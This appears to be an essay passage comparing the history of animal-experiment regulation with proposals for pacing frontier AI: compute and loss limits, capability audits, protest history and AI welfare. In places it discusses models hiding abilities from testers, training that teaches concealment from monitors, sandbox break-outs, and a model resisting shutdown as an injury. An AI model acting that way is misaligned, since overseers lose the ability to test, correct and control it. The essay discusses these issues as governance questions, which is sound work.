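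Kaplan's disclosure also matters for treaties, because monitors can find a huge data centre more easily than a small one. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) worried that unmonitored computers might soon be enough to build dangerous models. Another user replied that this depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities need. Anthropic's statement covered most of its models, and its most powerful ones may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Both points can be right, so a treaty based on computing power could work for some years, but probably fewer than its designers hoped.

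A different approach would limit the total computing power a company uses to improve its models, across all its training runs. This makes it more important to define which work counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to exempt some safety research and product development. Because companies would try to relabel other work to fit the exemptions, they would count doubtful cases as capability work. The simplest rule would count everything a company does, but that would also restrict safety research.

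### Counting how well a model predicts text

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure based on pre-training loss, which takes better algorithms into account. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.9 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing between about 2.5 equally likely options, and a loss of 0.7 to about two. A lower loss means better prediction, whether the improvement came from more chips or from better methods.

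*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) also published OpenAI's pretraining losses, although this helped competitors see where the company stood. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which analysed the figures for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Regulators might have missed this change if a ceiling on computing power had been in force.

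Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they have reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He expects important new abilities to appear at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

Kaplan mainly objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports his figures for OpenAI's models, which show how much this can matter. The score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

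| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, with almost equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. The scores came from tests with different settings, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), so small gaps may mean little, but the settings are unlikely to explain the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3. Kaplan also fears that a limit on loss alone would push companies towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. This would be like a laboratory meeting a target to use fewer mammals by using more fish.

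Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides each word into more pieces than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per piece without making its models better. Companies could also cheat by making a model appear weaker than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that predicts ordinary text badly because it does not use the letter Z. They still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing.

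A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also considers loss "directionally much better than just compute". Kaplan's figures do not contradict this, because he objects to loss as the only limit.

### Counting abilities directly

Kaplan would have testers score the finished model's abilities, check whether it could evade the systems that monitor it, and estimate how much AI was speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the companies would verify the results. Using the SAFE AI Act's power to limit capability growth would require measurements like these.

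This comes closest to measuring what people are worried about, as a severity target does for animals, but it is harder to do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that testers were struggling to keep up with the abilities that matter most for automated research. Nearly every model may pass an old test, and a harder one takes months to build. Unlike a mouse in an experiment, a model may also recognise a test and distort the result by hiding what it can do.

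Companies already hold much of the information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people and systems oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. If every developer reported on these subjects annually, AI would have something like Britain's animal statistics. The weakness, as with the Victorian returns, is that the people under scrutiny would supply the figures.

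The debate so far has been mostly between companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. A company in the lead can sincerely want a slower race, but it also benefits if its rivals cannot catch up.

### Small models as substitutes in dangerous experiments

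Some AI experiments are dangerous in themselves, whatever happens to the finished product. Suppose a company suspects that a new training method teaches models to hide their actions from monitors. If it tests the method on its most capable model, it may create the system it fears. It could first test the method on a much smaller model, as a toxicologist might test a chemical on cells in a dish.

The small models would need validation too. Researchers could take ten training methods known to cause deception in large models and ten known not to, and try all twenty on small models. If the results matched those from the large models for 18 of the 20, a regulator might accept small models for this question. It should not assume that they would work equally well for questions about hacking or biological weapons.

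Even then, the company would learn more from a positive result than from a negative one. If a small model learns to deceive, the company has good reason not to try the method on a large one, but a small model that does not may be too weak to deceive anyone. Toxicologists have the same problem with cells in a dish, which cannot show the effects of a chemical after the liver has turned it into something else. Patel and Han's largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of California's threshold, and a model trained at that threshold could behave very differently.

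A company can also make an experiment safer by isolating it, for example by testing an agent's hacking skills on a copy of a network with no connection to the outside world. Under the three Rs this is refinement, because the dangerous model still exists. The break-outs of summer 2026 showed that companies can be wrong about how well they have sealed a test environment. A regulator could still set an early date for ending hacking tests on systems with internet access, because the alternative is already available. This target would resemble the British one for skin tests, which covers a single practice that scientists already know how to replace.

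### Does a substitute have to come first?

Many scientists and companies argue that a deadline achieves little until a substitute exists. If only an animal test can show whether a chemical harms unborn children, a regulator that gives up the test must either approve the chemical without knowing whether it is safe for them or refuse it. ICMRA also wants replacement to be cautious, and expects each new method to be shown to work first. The Dutch and American targets seem to give this view only limited support. Both set dates for ending tests that nobody yet knew how to replace, but neither was legally binding, so they cannot show what a binding deadline would have achieved.

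The EU's rules on cosmetics are better evidence, and they count against the argument. The EU banned animal tests of cosmetic ingredients in 2009. In 2013 it completed a ban on selling cosmetics with newly tested ingredients, even if the tests were done abroad. It went ahead although scientists had no full replacement for some of the most complex tests, such as those for harm to reproduction. Companies continued to sell products made from older ingredients, and the deadlines gave them a reason to invest in alternatives. The ban did have a gap, because an EU court ruled in 2023 that chemicals law could still require animal tests on cosmetic ingredients to protect the workers who handle them.

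The EU could do this because most people can do without a new face cream, but giving up new medicines would be much harder. A target can be binding before a substitute exists if the public accepts going without what the old practice made possible.

A ceiling on frontier AI would require a sacrifice of this kind. A small model can replace a large one in some experiments, but not in the work the large one does for customers. Companies could keep selling their existing models, as cosmetics companies kept using their older ingredients, but scientists and patients would wait longer for what better models might achieve. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He still argues for slowing the growth in capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

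Anthropic has made a small sacrifice of this kind by delaying the pre-training of its next model by six weeks, one of the voluntary steps described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). This shows that a leading company can wait without a substitute, at least briefly, but a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it chooses.

The ban on selling animal-tested cosmetics suggests how a legal ceiling might deal with foreign rivals. A country or bloc with a large market could ban the sale of any model whose developer had broken the limit, wherever the training took place, which would reduce the commercial reward for cheating. But unlike cosmetics regulators, AI regulators would also face governments that wanted a model for their own army or intelligence service, and a sales ban would not deter them.

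Pachocki's proposed limits would stop AI development until better monitoring was ready, whereas animal tests generally continue until a replacement is ready. It would matter a great deal who decided that the monitoring was ready, because a company losing money during the wait would want to believe that its new monitor worked. An independent centre could test the monitor much as laboratories tested the blood-cell method. It could plant known examples of misbehaviour in an agent's records, count how many the monitor caught, and keep the limit in place if the monitor missed too many.

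## Why some oversight lasted, and where the comparison with AI fails

In 1896 a US Senate committee recommended a licensing law for animal experiments that copied much of the British Act of 1876 word for word. Congress never passed it, and the country had no federal law on laboratory animals until 1966. The British Act lasted 110 years. Because the two texts were so similar, their different outcomes help show what oversight needs besides a well-drafted law.

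### The American bill

The bill applied only to the District of Columbia, which Congress governed. The Senate Committee on the District of Columbia printed the original text in its report. Experimenters would need a licence from the city's commissioners, and three practising doctors and a professor would have to sign each application. As in Britain, a certificate would take effect after a week unless the authorities objected.

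The original American bill was stricter than the British Act in two ways. Inspectors would arrive without notice, and one of them would be an agent of the Washington Humane Society. The bill also left out the British certificate that allowed experiments without an anaesthetic. British officials counted injections of germs as such experiments, so under the same interpretation the American bill would have banned much of bacteriology. The committee recommended a modified version meant to answer some of the objections.

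Supporters of the bill took two days to collect several hundred signatures in Washington, including those of six Supreme Court justices. The commissioners asked three people to suggest changes to it. Two were doctors, the Army's Surgeon General and the city's health officer, and both insisted that no law was needed. The local medical society told Congress that the bill would "prevent" experiments, although it would only restrict them. Other opponents complained that the bill would put some of the Department of Agriculture's livestock research under city officials. The bill failed, as did later versions, and the long fight helped turn organised medicine into a political force.

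British scientists had proposed a licensing bill of their own in 1875, partly because they feared a harsher one and partly because the RSPCA had just taken some of them to court. American doctors were under less pressure. They also had a stronger case by 1896, because researchers had recently used animals to develop an antitoxin for diphtheria.

The Senate report cast doubt on the antitoxin over several paragraphs, and quoted a New York doctor who had seen no improvement in any case of the septic form of the disease. The antitoxin went on to save many lives. Frances Power Cobbe had warned her allies against arguing that the research was useless, because this implied that a useful discovery would weaken the moral case. Understanding Animal Research quotes her calling it a "very grave mistake on tactics", and notes that she often made it herself. Critics of frontier AI who call it useless likewise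 risk weakening their moral case if it proves useful.

### Five possible causes

The table compares the American bill with three laws that passed.

| | British Act, 1876 | American bill, 1896 | American Act, 1966 | British Act, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandal in scientists' own words | Yes, Klein's testimony | No | No | No |
| Moderates the government could deal with | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
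| Legal protection that scientists valued | Limits on prosecution | None that they wanted | No federal interference in the design of experiments | Confidentiality |
| Permanent ministry or agency | Home Office | City commissioners | Department of Agriculture | Home Office |
| Low cost to the growth of research | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Lasted 110 years | Never passed | Still in force | Still in force |

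Scandals based on scientists' own words seem to affect when a law passes more than how long it lasts. Klein's evidence came months before the Act of 1876, and the University of Pennsylvania's videotapes came the year before Congress made review committees compulsory. But the law of 1966 followed magazine stories about stolen and starving dogs, and the campaign for the 1986 Act grew partly from an undercover reporter's photographs. The Home Office was still issuing licences under the 1876 Act in 1950, when few people can still have been thinking about Klein.

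Moderates were present in all four cases, including the failure, so they are not enough on their own. The British abolition bill of 1883 did without them, and it had no chance once the government opposed it. Cobbe admitted in her autobiography that demanding total prohibition put her movement "at a great disadvantage" with people used to compromise. Understanding Animal Research blames this uncompromising stance for 140 years of "astonishingly little progress" towards her aims. That is too harsh, because letters from the public, some probably from abolitionists, helped the Home Office win time in Parliament for the 1986 Act. Cobbe had also tried compromise first, and doctors rewrote the result. She was unlucky as well. The minister in charge of the 1876 bill was away from London for much of June because his wife was dying, and the doctors organised in his absence.

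Legal protection for scientists is probably the clearest difference between the British Act of 1876 and the American bill of 1896. The British Act protected licence holders from hostile prosecutions, which gave them a reason to keep it. The American bill offered doctors protection too, but they faced little threat of prosecution. Oversight can also last without such a bargain. The EU's ban on selling animal-tested cosmetics is still in force, though it gave companies little in return.

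The case for a permanent agency is stronger. The scientists' own code of 1871 had nobody to enforce it, and it did not prevent Eugene Magnan's demonstration at Norwich. But an agency also needs a legal duty. The US Environmental Protection Agency had staff and money, but it could drop its target for reducing tests on mammals because the target existed only in a memo.

The least comfortable explanation is that some rules lasted because they burdened research so little. Humane societies, for example, spent decades trying to bring rats and mice under the American law, but Congress explicitly excluded them in 2002. Davies explains that it did so mainly because the Department of Agriculture did not have the money to oversee so many animals. The cosmetics ban again shows that a burdensome rule can survive, at least when the public can do without the product.

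These cases are too few to separate five causes, and they are not independent because the drafters of later laws borrowed from earlier ones. The evidence best supports a legal duty with a permanent agency to carry it out. Scientists' consent made the British law much easier to pass, but the law had to be weak to get that consent.

### The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences

Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) tried to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a testing company, by frightening away everyone who did business with it. Three British activists started the campaign in 1999, two years after a television documentary showed the company's staff mistreating beagles. The campaign's targets included the company's banks, suppliers, contractors and directors. Some activists firebombed employees' cars.

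The campaign against Huntingdon, a private laboratory, nearly worked. Animal Aid's *Huntingdon's 11th hour reprieve* (2001) describes how the Royal Bank of Scotland threatened to call in a £22.5 million overdraft, which would probably have ruined the company. Anonymous American backers rescued it. The British government then provided it with banking services, and in December 2002 agreed to insure it as well. According to Times Higher Education, the trade secretary, Patricia Hewitt, told Parliament that this would protect the company from "criminal intimidation and assault".

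In 2005 Parliament also created a specific criminal offence of interfering with contracts in order to harm an animal research organisation. The Independent's *Animal rights group ends 15-year campaign against experiments at Huntingdon* reports that courts jailed dozens of activists and that SHAC gave up after 15 years, blaming government repression; the laboratory was still open at that point.

The campaign showed that a company can be most vulnerable through its suppliers, and that intimidating them works. But it did not produce a new licence condition, inspector or committee. It probably made oversight less visible to the public, because the danger of harassment is a main reason the Home Office still does not name laboratories that break the rules. The secret filming of 1997 did more to hold people legally accountable, since two technicians pleaded guilty to cruelty.

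AI campaigners who copied SHAC would face much richer companies than SHAC did, and governments that regard those companies as national assets. The firebomb at Sam Altman's gate in April 2026 suggests that some people may try anyway. On the British evidence, the most likely result would be that the companies are better protected and the public is told less.

### What research finds about disruptive protest

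Peaceful disruption has a better record than violence, though its effects are uncertain. *Better for Animals*, Animal Charity Evaluators' research review for people who fund and run animal campaigns, finds strong evidence that nonviolent protest is safer and more successful than violence. However, it reports only low to moderate confidence in its overall assessment of protest.

The effect researchers find depends partly on when they measure it. In 2023 the group Animal Rising disrupted the Grand National, a British horse race. Immediately afterwards, people who had heard about the protest had more negative attitudes towards animals. Six months later that link had disappeared. The group had gained donations and members, and the following year the race's organisers changed several rules to protect horses. It is not known how much of this the protest caused.

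Three American experiments on different causes found that tactics such as blocking traffic made people more aware of an issue but less sympathetic to it. Activists said they used these tactics because they expected to gain support. In another study, British and Australian participants who read about a vegan protest thought worse of vegans whether or not the protest was disruptive.

Protesters may still help moderates by making them look reasonable, which researchers call a radical flank effect. Polling linked the disruptive climate group Just Stop Oil to greater support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth. Other studies found that extreme tactics discredited a whole movement. In one survey of 120 experts on social change, 69% thought disruption was effective for causes with high public support, but only 30% thought so for unpopular causes. Most American adults think AI is developing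 too fast, so disruption may work better for AI campaigners than for those with unpopular causes. However, the expert survey measured opinions, not the results of protests.

### Protests against other technologies

Protesters have tried to restrain other fields besides animal experiments. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, looked at several of them in response to a book by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Suleyman had argued that general-purpose technologies such as electricity almost always spread despite efforts to stop them. Harrison replied that AI is more like technologies developed by a few powerful companies or governments, and that protesters have sometimes held these back.

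For each case, he estimated how much protest raised the probability of the outcome. If an event had a 20% chance without protest and a 50% chance with it, the effect is 30 percentage points.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Britain's stronger climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment related to cooling the planet | 30–60 |
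| Europe's unofficial halt to new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| National bans on ozone-destroying CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Nuclear arms treaties that followed Reagan's shift | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan's decision to give up nuclear weapons, 1990s | 5–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |

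These numbers are subjective. Harrison says he spent only a few hours researching each case, and he had taken part in AI protests. He also chose cases in which somebody had restrained a technology and protest might have helped, so the table cannot show how often protest fails.

The estimates provide a rough check on the animal cases and support two points. Outside pressure seems to work best alongside experts inside government, as it did in the 1980s, when ministers were receiving many letters and had a moderate alliance to negotiate with. In Kazakhstan, demonstrators helped to close a nuclear test site, while a network of American and Soviet experts persuaded two US senators to create a programme that provided money and technical help for removing the weapons. A shocking event also helps, but it need not be a catastrophe caused by the technology. European opinion turned against modified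 crops around the time of mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which involved those crops.

The estimates suggest that restraint can happen even when it is expensive. Germany gave up nuclear power at great expense, and completed its exit after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices. But most of Harrison's cases are bans, cancellations or promises, so they provide little evidence about whether protest can create an inspectorate that is still working 50 years later.

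### Where the comparison with AI fails

#### Whom the rules protect

Animal law lets an inspector approve an experiment that is certain to harm a mouse because it might benefit people. No government could openly license an AI project on the same grounds if the project was expected to kill bystanders. The rules for AI would have to limit risks to people who gain little from a project and never agreed to it.

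But governments already set a level of risk they consider acceptable for aircraft, medicines and nuclear power, and inspect companies against it. People can also vote and sue, which animals cannot, so AI oversight should have a stronger political base. This difference weakens the case for copying the harm-benefit test, but not for licences or inspection.

#### A failure that nobody can undo

Animal oversight improved by trial and error. When the heating failed in a British animal building, the Home Office could investigate and the laboratory could repair the system. Even after the worst abuses, people could still change the law. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, people might not be able to correct the failure.

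If developers carry out 20 dangerous projects a year, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. An inspectorate that prevented nine out of ten such disasters would reduce this to about 2%. Stopping 90% of serious failures would be an excellent record in animal research, but many people would find a 2% chance of irreversible disaster unacceptable.

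The numbers are invented, and critics who consider AI a normal technology would put the risk at close to zero. They can also argue that most AI failures, such as fraud or a hacked network, are recoverable, and that learning from small failures prevents large ones. The break-outs of summer 2026 gave regulators that kind of warning. This argument is convincing for most harms, but it fails if the first serious loss of control is irreversible. The history of animal experiments offers no evidence about how to govern such a risk.

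#### The speed of change

Britain took 21 years to turn the Littlewood Committee's report into a new Act, and Europe took about 30 to replace the rabbit fever test. AI companies release new models every few months. A law that named particular tests or computing thresholds could be out of date before it took effect.

A licensing law can cover new kinds of research without naming them. The 1876 Act let the Home Secretary attach conditions to a licence, so officials could deal with the new field of bacteriology without asking for new powers. Davies argues that licences are more flexible than they look, because they make licence holders responsible for much of the day-to-day control. But this flexibility favoured the researchers, as officials fitted bacteriology into the old rules and experiments multiplied. An AI regulator with similar discretion could tighten its conditions every month, but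 it could also approve whatever the companies did next.

#### A few rich companies

Hundreds of universities, hospitals and companies do animal research, while a handful of companies build the leading AI models. These AI companies can outspend a regulator, hire its staff and speak to ministers directly. Harrison suspects that universities give way to public pressure more easily than companies that have invested billions, which may be why protest had so much effect on the Harvard experiment.

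Rich companies sometimes lose, however. Biotechnology firms spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, and Monsanto spent $5 million on one advertising campaign in Europe. Europe still stopped approving new genetically modified crops. American farmers kept planting modified crops on a huge scale, which suggests that governments find it easier to restrict an industry based abroad. Most leading AI companies are American, so this precedent is more encouraging for campaigners in Europe than in the United States.

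A small field does not necessarily escape regulation. Britain's few physiologists could not prevent the Act of 1876, though within a decade their allies were vetting licence applications. Because there are so few AI developers, a regulator could get to know each one well, but it could just as easily come to depend on them.

#### National rivalry

The Royal Commission of 1876 feared that a ban would drive physiologists abroad, so competition between countries is not new. Losing a laboratory to Germany hurt British science, but no minister thought it would decide a war. Many officials think AI could decide one, so a government that slowed its own developers would worry about what Chinese developers were doing.

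Common rules are one answer to rivalry between countries. The EU set minimum standards for laboratory animals and, to prevent new trade barriers, let member states keep stricter rules only if they already had them. American accreditation also spread standards to laboratories abroad, partly because research partners valued it. Both worked among countries that wanted to trade and collaborate. Harrison's cases from the nuclear arms race are closer to AI, and they show that rivalry does not always prevent restraint. But his estimates for the arms treaties and for Kazakhstan are much lower than for Reagan's change of course, and Kazakhstan had American help to disarm. A treaty on AI would need similar help, as well as a way to detect cheating.

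#### Research done by AI

Unlike laboratory animals, AI systems help do the research. They already write code and run tests for the companies that build them, so part of the research workforce is also what regulators want to control. A personal licence depends on training people and on their fear of losing their careers, and neither applies to a model. Thousands of agents can also do more work in a night than an inspector can review in a month.

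The company could still be responsible for everything its AI agents do, as the holder of a British establishment licence is responsible for a whole building. Inspectors could also use AI to search the records. But an inspector who relied on the inspected company's model would not be independent, and a model from another company might miss the same problems. This difference has the fewest precedents. The safest rule to borrow is probably the simplest, that a named person must approve certain steps, such as changes to the training of a more capable model.

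### Harm to AI systems

If some AI systems can suffer, an AI experiment, like an animal experiment, could harm its subject. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue that there is a "realistic possibility" that some systems will be conscious or have interests of their own by about 2035, though they do not claim that this is certain or even likely. Anthropic paid for some of the paper's early research, and one of the main contributors joined the company that autumn.

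The report starts from the method scientists use for animals whose feelings are in doubt. Researchers look for markers, such as behaviour that accompanies pain in people or brain structures linked to it. Each marker they find makes suffering more probable but doesn't prove it. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, who contributed to the report, had used this method with colleagues in 2021 to study octopuses, crabs and their relatives. The British government extended its animal welfare law as they recommended.

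Judging feeling from behavior works less well for AI. When an injured crab guards its wound, evolution gives some reason to think it feels something like what a person would. A language model learns from human writing, so it can produce a convincing description of pain without feeling any. Long and colleagues therefore give more weight to how a system is built than to how it behaves. They also treat mistakes in both directions as serious, since people could ignore suffering in vast numbers of copies of a model or sacrifice human interests to protect software that feels nothing.

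Long and colleagues call animal committees a "useful partial model" for overseeing research that might harm AI systems, but note that many researchers find these committees too burdensome, while many ethicists find them far too permissive. The record of American committees, on which animal researchers hold most of the seats, gives good reason to agree with the ethicists. Long and colleagues suggest combining committees with other models, such as the boards that protect human volunteers and assemblies of randomly chosen citizens. As a first step, they want each AI company to appoint an AI welfare officer who can see relevant information and make recommendations but cannot set policy alone.

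A committee could apply the three Rs before anyone knew whether a model could suffer. Suppose a company wants to find out whether threats make a model break its safety rules. Members could ask whether the team could learn the same thing from a simpler model or from 1,000 conversations instead of 100,000, and whether it could end each conversation once it had a result. None of this would take much money or effort. The hard cases would be tests that protect people and might distress the model, because a committee that blocked them could make AI more dangerous. For this reason, Long and colleagues want companies' safety and welfare teams to work together.

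Anthropic took a smaller step in October 2026, when it banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models (Shanklin, *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior' toward its AI*, 2026). CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) quotes the company as limiting the ban to "extreme cases" in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". The ban was to apply from 12 November. It drew a backlash within days of the announcement and started a debate about empathy and users' control of the software, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026).

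The ban is closer to the cruelty law of 1822 than to the Act of 1876. It forbids pointless cruelty by customers but doesn't cover the company's own experiments, which have a purpose. Victorian law had the same gap, because it was much easier to convict a carter for beating a horse than a scientist for cutting one open. The company also wrote the ban, enforces it and can repeal it.

Suleyman, who now leads Microsoft's AI division, thinks even this much is a mistake. He argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). In TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026), he calls protecting the welfare of models "very dangerous". His main worry is that a model trained to believe its welfare matters will be very hard to control, since it may treat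 shutdown or correction as an injury.

This is a serious objection to some ways of training models, and Long and colleagues do hold the position Suleyman criticizes, since they want models to acknowledge in their answers that AI welfare is an open question. The objection is weaker against a committee that reviews what researchers do, because the committee need not tell the model anything. Suleyman's confidence that AI systems cannot suffer is also hard to justify while scientists disagree about what consciousness requires. Companies on both sides have something to gain, since a firm that sells AI as a tool would rather not have obligations to it, and a firm known for its conscience may attract customers by showing concern.
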